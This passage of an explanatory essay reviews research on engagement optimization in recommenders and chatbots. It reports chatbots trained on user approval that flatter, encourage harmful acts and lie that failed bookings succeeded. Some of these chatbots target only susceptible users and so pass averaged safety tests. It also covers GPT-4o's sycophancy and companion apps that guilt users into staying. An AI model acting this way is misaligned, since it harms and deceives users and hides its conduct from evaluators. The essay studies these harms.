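The researchers then scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a feed of random items. The penalized version trained on all three scores with equal weight, so it lost reward for content that would have appealed only to users it had changed. These are averages over 1,000 simulated runs:

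| Recommender | Preferences at the time (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items it recommended would have been worth roughly nothing to the same users with their original tastes. The penalty corrected this but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a "slight expense", but a company that sells advertising might not consider the loss slight.

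A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. They then trained two more recommenders in simulations using this model, one with the penalty and one without. The sum of the three scores was 15.52 for the penalized recommender and 3.36 for the unpenalized one. The model's estimates put the two in the right order, but its estimate for the unpenalized one was too high, at 7.17. An audit based on such a model might therefore understate the problem.

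All of this is evidence about what can happen. The researchers say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would respond to the incentive to change users, and that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

The penalty also requires someone to decide which shifts are safe. In the simulation, the researchers chose two baselines for this, and neither is neutral. Scoring by initial preferences also penalizes welcome changes, as with the reluctant music pupil. The random feed was meant to approximate having no recommender, but it also shifted the simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. On a real platform, the random feed's effect would depend on the catalog, so a company that bought more of one kind of content would change what counted as a natural shift.

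Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, propose that a recommender should try to keep users' preferences roughly where they started. They show that it can do this by choosing a suitable mix of items, provided that the available content is varied enough. This avoids manipulation but has the same drawback as scoring by initial preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight possible objectives and finds a fault in each. Scoring by a person's final preferences allows the tampering already described, and scoring by initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In the paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Bob's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep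 him there. A stricter rule permits only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no AI, but in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

So choosing a baseline is a value judgment, and in practice the company makes it unless users or regulators do. The company would also set the size of the penalty. In the thirty-day example, a penalty of 79 minutes would look like a safeguard but have no effect.

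### Chatbots trained on approval

Like clicks, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reward a chatbot for influencing its users. A chatbot can learn from these ratings, which cost the company nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training can do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it talked with users simulated by other language models, which approved or disapproved of its replies. The training then made approved replies more likely.

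Within a few rounds, the model behaved badly in all four settings the researchers tried. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and who rewarded support for it. It learned to agree with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views. When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

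The remaining setting comes closest to a preference shift. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the model's later replies. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The reward depended on changing what users did, whereas in the therapy setting the model exploited wishes they already had. The researchers concede that the smoking setup is unrealistic.

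They also tested what would happen if only a few users rewarded bad behavior. In the therapy setting, they made 2% of users susceptible and included background details suggesting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Because the conversation revealed which group a user belonged to, treating the groups differently earned the highest total reward. The model learned to target susceptible users even when the details did not describe them as gullible.

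Tests that average over all users can easily miss this. If 2% of users were susceptible and the model misbehaved with all of them and nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two bad ones. On standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues' remedies were only partly effective. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

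Harmful behavior also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. However, all the users were simulated, and the main experiments rewarded only one or two exchanges at a time. The researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people give feedback of this kind. That assumption is modest, but it gives little indication of how often a commercial chatbot, which is also trained on many other signals, would develop the same behavior.

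Training a model to compete for an audience can also make its writing more misleading or harmful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between competing messages, and the models trained on the winning messages. The rate of misleading or harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful.

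The most striking result was in Qwen's social media posts, where training raised the share containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% and the model's win rate against its untrained version to 57.5%. One of the trained model's posts gave a bombing's death toll as 80, when the figure in the news article was "at least 78". Llama's posts also became more popular with training, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training can therefore make posts more popular without increasing disinformation, and the result depends on the model and the task.

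El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training on a simulated audience can make a pitch more persuasive to a real one. The audience's tastes stayed fixed throughout, so the experiments show how competition changes messages but don't test how people change after reading them.

### Engagement training in live products

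Companies have used similar methods on real users. An early documented case is Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research made these chatbots more engaging. A six-billion-parameter model, which the company had fine-tuned on novels, wrote four possible replies to each message. The company left this model unchanged and added a second one to predict which reply was most likely to keep the user talking without requesting a different answer. The app then showed that reply.

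Chai tested this on new users over 30 days. The share who were active on day 30 was 30.3% higher, in relative terms, with the filter than without it. A filter trained only to predict whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. One trained only to predict whether the user would accept the reply lengthened conversations by 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%.

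In another test, Chai trained the filter to predict which replies would get the top rating of four stars. Conversations became only 1.2% longer, within the margin of error, so the replies people rated most highly were apparently not the ones that kept them talking. Chai measured what users did, not what they wanted, so the higher retention could mean that users had formed a new habit or simply that the product was more entertaining.

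The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

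OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tried a handful in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this "the wrong call".

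GPT-4o's training signal was much like the one Williams and colleagues had simulated a few months earlier, and both rewarded telling users what they liked to hear. But GPT-4o's sycophancy was widespread, and vocal users complained right away. If the model had flattered only the people who rewarded flattery, it would have given most other users ordinary replies, and the company might not have received complaints until much later.

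In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if users soon tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But in the thirty-day example, the system gains from changing the user's tastes because it optimizes for the long term, and a user whose tastes have changed may report being satisfied. The promise is reassuring only if OpenAI also checks how users came to be satisfied.

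Some users were attached to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI introduced the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some felt they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) described another revolt when the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it daily. The model may have created the attachment, or it may have suited people who had always wanted a warmer chatbot. We can't tell which without a measurement from before they used it.

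Across these studies, changes in preferences appear only in simulations, where researchers can observe them directly:

| Source | Setting | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* | Simulated users | Users' content preferences |
| Carroll and colleagues | Simulated users | Users' content preferences |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | The chatbot's replies and, in one setting, users' actions |
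| El and Zou | Simulated audiences, plus one test with people | The messages |
| Irvine and colleagues | Live app | Conversation length and return visits |
| OpenAI; Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Live product | The chatbot's tone and, in A/B tests, return visits |

### Short horizons and repeated tests

A skeptic can object, with good support, that deployed recommenders mostly plan over short horizons, so the incentive in the thirty-day example rarely operates. Carroll and colleagues described recommenders as traditionally myopic, though they saw a growing trend toward long-term training, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Xue and colleagues explain that long horizons are difficult because, when someone starts visiting an app more often, the signal is late and noisy, and nobody can tell which recommendation was responsible. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding their chatbot over as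 many as ten steps, but training became so unstable that harmful behavior did not increase much beyond what one or two steps had produced.

But a feed can shift tastes without planning to. Dean and Morgenstern represent a user's preferences as an arrow p and an item as an arrow q, both of length 1. The user's liking for the item is p·q, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After the user consumes the item, the preferences become

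p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the user is. Someone who likes an item moves toward it, and someone who dislikes it moves away. Take a user who mildly likes an item, with p·q = 0.5, and let η be 0.1. If the feed keeps showing that item, the user's liking rises to 0.83 after 10 showings and 0.97 after 20. A recommender that simply repeats whatever got a good response will produce this shift. The model leaves out boredom, which works against it in real life.

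The company's own testing can also have the same effect as planning. Suppose an operator has two versions of a feed, one that always shows A and one that always shows B, so neither plans ahead. The operator gives each version to a group of users and keeps the one with more viewing. After a 7-day test, A wins by 70 minutes to 58, but after a 14-day test, B wins by 156 to 140. The length of the test determines which version the operator keeps, just as the planning horizon determined the choice before.

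Retention tests can favor the shift even more strongly. Chai measured the share of new users active on day 30, regardless of earlier activity. In the example, such a test would compare B's 14 minutes on the last day with A's 10 and ignore the five poor days at the start. The winner then becomes the standard version, and the next test starts with users whose tastes have already shifted. Testing can also let a hidden incentive affect which version is chosen, since the tests reward long-term effects that each version's training ignored.

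OpenAI's choice of HH shows that this kind of selection happens. Among candidates that had passed its other evaluations, the company selected for users' approval and return visits, and the most flattering style won even though no one had set out to build it. The pressure continued afterwards, when Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

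Selection by testing is still weaker than planning, because it can only choose among versions that somebody has built. Most of the winning versions may also be better products in ordinary ways. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay to Chai's replies shortened conversations by 3%, so a faster server would win an engagement test without changing what anybody wants. To tell whether a winning version had changed users' preferences, a company would need to measure their choices before and after they used it.

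## What recommendation feeds do to reward learning

Most public evidence about how feeds affect people comes from outside researchers, who have scanned people's brains as they watched videos, analyzed years of posts and paid people to spend less time on their phones. They have good evidence that feeds activate reward circuitry and that likes influence what people post and how often, but much weaker evidence that feeds change the circuitry itself.

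### Brain activity during short videos

*A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* describes an experiment in which Su, Zhou and colleagues scanned 30 TikTok users with an average age of 23.7. Participants watched videos they had not seen before, some that TikTok had chosen for their own accounts and some that it recommends to new users. The personalized videos produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a group of regions that are most active when people daydream or think about themselves. They also produced more activity in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons.

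So personalization seems to affect reward circuitry, at least in a small group of young people who already used the app. But TikTok had chosen those videos because these viewers would probably watch them, and a favorite film or song might have had the same effect. And the scans measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity that can't show how much dopamine the neurons released.

*Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior*, which began with experiments on animals, includes a similar comparison in people. Clips that TikTok's algorithm suggested for each person raised activity, compared with rest, in the two regions named in the title. Randomly assembled clips activated similar regions, so part of the response is probably to short videos in general.

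*Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds* (Setionago, 2026) reports on an experiment led by Tiantian Hong of Zhejiang University. In a brain scanner, 56 young adults watched two six-minute blocks of short videos and could skip videos whenever they wanted. During videos they watched to the end, activity fell below baseline in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people monitor their own behavior, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps them resist distraction. During videos they skipped before halfway, activity stayed near baseline in the cingulate region but still fell in the prefrontal one.

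"Shuts down" is too strong for a temporary dip. The cause of the dip is also unclear, because the researchers counted a video as liked if the participant didn't skip it. The monitoring region helps with decisions like whether to skip, so activity there may have been higher because people were about to skip. The researchers did not ask participants to rate the videos, and did not assess compulsive use in detail.

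Likes also activate reward circuitry. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* cites two experiments by Sherman and colleagues, in which adolescents and young adults used a simulated social media feed in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventral striatum rose both when they gave likes and when they received them. People receive likes after they post something, so received likes could reinforce posting in a way that a funny video cannot.

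### How likes affect posting

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people space their posts as a laboratory animal spaces its presses of a lever. In the theory they used, posting takes effort, and posting again quickly takes more. Waiting has a cost too, because someone who isn't posting misses out on likes, and misses more of them when likes have been plentiful. Let τ be the time between posts, C the person's sensitivity to effort and R̄ the average rate of reward. A simple way to write the cost of waiting for a time τ is

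C/τ + R̄τ

which is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄). If C = 4 and R̄ = 1, the best interval is 2 days. If R̄ rises to 4, the best interval falls to 1 day. Nobody has to calculate this. In the researchers' model, people adjust the interval a little after each post, according to a reward prediction error.

The researchers fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, which covered men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. The gap between a user's Instagram posts was about 18% (roughly 8 hours) shorter when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gap was 8% to 18% shorter.

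The likes in these data weren't randomly assigned, though, so something else could have affected both likes and posting. A person on vacation, for example, might take better photos, get more likes and post more often. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes on an imitation social network. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This shows that getting more likes can cause people to post sooner, but not that the effect lasts once the likes stop.

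The researchers also sorted users into four groups by how they learned, and one group hardly responded to likes at all. Instagram users with many followers seemed to get less out of each additional like.

Habit explains some posting behavior that rewards do not. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users. One model assumed that users post at a fixed rate, another that they repeat their recent pace regardless of likes, and another that they respond only to likes. The best models combined habit with reward learning and also fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. People tended to post again sooner after a post that got more likes than usual, a pattern that the models without reward learning could not reproduce.

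The most frequent posters relied more on habit, which here means only that a person's recent pace of posting predicts their next post. Someone who tweets every morning for work could look habitual in the data while having a good reason to continue. If frequent posters do act out of habit, they might keep posting for some time after the likes stopped, and changing the rewards might affect their behavior less than changing the app's interface. Turner and colleagues found no link between people's learning style and their well-being, though they caution that the study may have been too small to detect one.

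Likes can also influence what people say. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognize moral outrage in tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. If a user's outraged tweets got twice as much feedback as usual one day, they expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate accounts for how much the person usually tweeted, their number of followers and the feedback on their other tweets.

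An effect of 2–3% is small, but the researchers argue that it could add up over time, and that political leaders and others with large followings may see their feedback rise by far more than 100%. However, the effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, as one would expect if they had already learned what their followers reward.

Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a new "network", then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes, and participants chose them more and more often. But those who had just seen a mostly outraged feed had learned from other people's posts before receiving any likes themselves, and favored outrage from the first choice by odds of about five to one.

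A feed can therefore influence how people express themselves through the rewards it delivers and the examples it shows. The company has some control over both, because its ranking determines how many people see a post and can like it. If outrage draws engagement, ranking by engagement will show outraged posts to more people and earn their writers more likes, even if the company doesn't want outrage.

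None of these studies varied the ranking, so they can't show how much of the learning is due to the company's objective rather than to other users' tastes. They also measured posting, though many people mostly scroll. Brady and colleagues measured expressions of outrage, not the emotion itself. Someone may learn to write angrier tweets without becoming angrier, which would change their behavior but hardly what they want.

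### Whether heavy use resembles addiction

News stories often describe heavy users as dopamine addicts. The usual theory behind this claim is incentive sensitization, which holds that repeated drug use makes people want the drug more and more while their liking for it stays the same or falls. *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok has the same effect.

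In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 repeatedly chose whether to make a physical or mental effort, matched to their ability, to earn time on TikTok or, in a separate session, Netflix. The researchers measured wanting as a person's general willingness to make the effort, using a model to separate it from the person's responses to the size of the reward and the difficulty of the task. They found no difference in wanting between TikTok and Netflix, but participants liked TikTok less, so the gap between wanting and liking was wider for TikTok.

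The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. The first group showed no stronger wanting than the second, and scores on a standard questionnaire about social media addiction were unrelated to wanting in both experiments. People who felt addicted enjoyed TikTok more than the others, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

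Participants in the second experiment also worked for a version of TikTok in black and white with no sound. They enjoyed this version far less but were about as willing to work for it. Addiction researchers look for this kind of persistence, in which people keep pursuing a reward after it has lost its value. Gunschera and colleagues emphasize that people who felt addicted were no more persistent than the others, which counts against addiction as the explanation. Still, it is odd that neither group's willingness fell much. Regular users of all kinds may pursue TikTok partly out of habit, or the measure of willingness may be too crude to detect a change in enjoyment.

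The evidence for "no difference" was also modest. In the comparison with Netflix, the data were about three times as likely if wanting was the same for both as if it differed. In the comparison between the two groups, they were only about one and a half times as likely. Netflix is also an awkward control, since it too recommends videos and plays the next episode automatically. If both services increased wanting by the same amount, the first experiment would not have detected it.

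These results are a good reason to doubt that TikTok acts on the brain like a drug. They are much weaker evidence against a preference shift, because people can learn to want something through ordinary reinforcement without becoming addicted to it. Inversion requires only that the company's objective determines what they learn to want.

### Changes in the brain over time

A stronger claim is that feeds alter how sensitive people are to rewards. The best-known evidence is *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media* (Maza, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which followed 169 students from three middle schools in rural North Carolina. At the start, when they were about 12 or 13, the students reported how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The researchers then invited them for a brain scan once a year for three years.

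In the scanner, students saw a cue showing whether a quick button press could earn them a happy face or spare them an angry one. The researchers measured brain activity while the students waited. Activity in a cluster including the amygdala and ventral striatum started lower in students who checked social media more than 15 times a day than in students who rarely or never checked. Over the following years, it rose in the frequent checkers and fell in the other group.

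The two groups already differed at the first scan, so we can't conclude that checking made the first group more sensitive to social rewards. Their earlier use of social media may have caused that initial difference, or students whose brains were already developing differently may have been more drawn to checking. Maza and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish these explanations. They also asked about checking only once, so they don't know whether the heavy checkers remained heavy checkers.

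The pattern was the same whether students were hoping for a happy face or trying to avoid an angry one, so it isn't specific to reward and may reflect greater concern about other people's reactions in general. Maza and colleagues say the change could become a problem for some students and a useful adaptation to a digital social life for others. *Navigating the Algorithm*, a 2026 review, notes that other studies of screen use and brain development found no effect on how the brain is functionally organized.

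The evidence on brain structure is weaker still, because most of it compares heavier and lighter users at a single point in time. The findings are also hard to reconcile. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* cites studies that link excessive use to less gray matter in the striatum, and suggests that the loss could disturb reward processing. PsyPost's *Does TikTok really cause brain rot?* describes a study that linked short-video addiction to more gray matter in the orbitofrontal cortex, which also helps process rewards, and interprets the extra volume as a sign of heightened sensitivity. Differences in brain volume explain little about compulsive use if researchers can attribute it to either less tissue or more.

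In May 2026, *Association between usage intensity of short video platforms and altered brain function* still described the neural basis of short-video overuse as unclear. Resolving this would require an experiment that assigned some people to use feeds more and others less.

### Feeds and considered preferences

Economists have come closer to such an experiment, though they measured behavior rather than brain activity. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid a randomly chosen group to cut back for three weeks. While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. It still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in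 the three weeks after that.

This is some of the best evidence that using these apps changes how much people want to use them later. The payments had stopped and the apps were the same, so the most natural explanation is that people had partly lost a habit. It also suggests that three weeks is long enough to reverse the habit at least partly.

The researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody paid these people to use the limits, but they cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who were content with their use would have had little reason to limit it. The researchers fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

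The 31% depends on the model's assumptions, and people who volunteer for a study of phone use may be unusually keen to cut down. The experiment changed how much people used the apps but not the apps' design, so it can't show how much of the habit is due to engagement ranking and how much would form around any entertaining app. But it does show that how much people use the apps differs substantially from how much they want to on reflection, and companies should be optimizing for the second rather than the first.

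In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about tweets from the top of their engagement-ranked timelines and about the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%.

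Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets it chose, which they said made them feel worse about the other side. Re-ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to favor tweets from the user's own political side.

The audit shows that ranking by engagement and ranking by stated preference select different tweets, which is the difference the counterfactual test is meant to detect. But a quick judgment about a tweet isn't quite a considered preference, and a one-time survey can't show whether the algorithm had changed anyone's tastes.

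### Experiments that change the ranking

If a company's objective determines what a feed does to people, a different ranking should have different effects. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave random groups of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization and knowledge did not change significantly.

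The drop in time spent shows that the algorithm was very good at keeping people on the platform, and it explains why a company might be reluctant to switch it off. The lack of change in attitudes supports the skeptics, although political attitudes are among the harder things to shift in three months. A chronological feed also only stops selecting for engagement. It isn't designed to serve considered preferences, and it can fill up with whatever the most prolific accounts post.

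More targeted changes have had some effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign, without needing the company's permission. For ten days, some participants saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw more. Seeing fewer of these posts raised participants' warmth toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more lowered it by about the same amount.

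The two-point shift is modest, and ten days is too short to establish that it lasts. But because the researchers assigned the rankings at random, the experiment shows that ranking alone can change how people feel, even when the same accounts and posts are available.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, describes one way a feed algorithm's effects can continue after people stop using it. Over seven weeks in 2023, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and some of their political views became more conservative. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they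 still saw after it was switched off.

A change in ranking can have a lasting effect through the accounts people choose to follow, even if the brain's sensitivity to reward doesn't change. Switching off an algorithm is therefore a poor test of what it has already done, because someone whose habits and list of accounts have adapted to a feed will keep some of its influence.

### Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora could have been a test of whether a company would give up engagement for considered preferences. In September 2025, Altman warned about an "RL-optimized slop feed" and promised to optimize for long-term satisfaction. As safeguards, OpenAI would periodically check how Sora was affecting users' mood and well-being, and would let users tell the feed what they wanted, such as relaxing videos or videos on a single interest. These instructions would give users some say over what the feed optimizes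 for, which a record of their clicks does not.

The test never finished because OpenAI dropped the app in March 2026, about six months after launch, just as the period over which Altman had said users should judge it was ending. The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) says that generating video took too much computing power while OpenAI's rivals were advancing, although its headline gives the app's pull on users as the reason. If the article is right, OpenAI was responding to the price of computing, as the operator in the earlier app example responded to the price of attention. The closure doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise.

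According to the same article, Altman made himself use TikTok to learn from it while OpenAI was building Sora. He began with 10 minutes before bed, later watched for an hour at a time, and one Saturday watched for three. He compared his enjoyment of it to that of a drug, and he deleted the app. The deletion counts against The Next Web's conclusion that even someone who understood the algorithm could not resist it. By his own account, he liked TikTok as well as wanting it, but decided on reflection that he would be better off without it. An app could therefore score well on enjoyment and still fail to serve its users' considered preferences.

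### Courts and regulators

Courts and regulators have begun to treat this kind of design as a legal matter. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender system. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

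In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The jury had to decide whether the companies had been careless and whether that had harmed her. Its verdict about one user can't settle whether feeds change reward circuitry in people generally.

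## What companion apps and persuasive chatbots do to their users

A feed can only choose which post or video to show next, while a chatbot writes each reply for one person in response to what they just wrote. A companion app is a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal relationship, so it does this day after day under the same name. If engagement tuning can change what people want through a feed, it might do so more easily through conversation. The effect is also easier to study in chatbots, because researchers can alter a chatbot's personality and randomly assign people to talk to different versions for weeks.

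For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so these questions aren't limited to companion apps.

### What conversation adds to a feed

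Giving a chatbot memory, so that it can ask how yesterday's job interview went, seems to increase people's attachment to it less than one would expect. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, half the participants talked to a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the other half. But they didn't find it more likeable or engaging, and memory had little effect on attachment. A warm manner may partly substitute for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warmer version were more inclined to think it remembered them.

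A chatbot can also approve of its user in every reply, whereas people on a social network have to post something and wait for others to like it. A research summary from Stanford SCALE describes an analysis in which AI companions mirrored users' emotions from one message to the next and consistently overdid love and optimism. They also went along with 60–70% of sexual and violent messages.

Some companies turn affection into a score. Users of Ani, a companion in xAI's chatbot Grok, unlock higher levels of affection by talking to it, and Kate Conger's article on xAI reported that the company's companions give points for long conversations. Such scores reward users for talking more, which is also what engagement metrics measure.

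Unlike users of a feed, some chatbot users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the software a chance to respond. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving. Apps can also appeal to users who are deleting their accounts. Neuroscience News quotes a Character.ai message that warned these users they would lose "the love we shared".

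### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond to a farewell. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, and they repeated this 200 times on each app. They judged 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They found no manipulative replies on the sixth app, Flourish. In some of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it pleaded, hinted at a secret, or described grabbing the user's arm.

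The researchers take the contrast with Flourish as a sign that design intent matters, and it may, but the audit can't show that any company planned these replies. Users create many of the characters on these apps, and language models learn partly from fiction, in which characters often beg each other to stay. Chai had publicly described filtering its chatbots' replies for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. That doesn't fit a simple link between engagement tuning and clingy goodbyes, although Chai may have changed its methods after describing them.

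Whatever their origin, the replies keep users talking after they say goodbye. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one reply from a similar set and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

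| Reply to the farewell | Further time (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

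Curiosity explained some of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave, and that many were just being polite.

An engagement metric would count all of this as success. The hint would score highest, since it kept people chatting longest, and it made them no more likely to say they would quit. A company that tested the six replies and kept the one that added the most time without losing customers would choose the hint, even if nobody there wanted to manipulate anyone.

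Still, this is manipulation more than training. The effect lasted about a minute and a half, and nobody checked whether the hint would work a tenth time. If nothing interesting followed the hint, the reward prediction error would be negative each time, and users should learn to ignore the hint. Researchers have to follow the same people for longer to find out whether chatbots change what people want.

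### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 1,996 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which the researchers adjusted with a steering vector, a fixed pattern v that they added to the model's internal activity h:

h → h + λv

With λ at 1, the most "relationship-seeking" setting, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user. With λ at −1, it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ and to conversations about either their emotional life or British politics.

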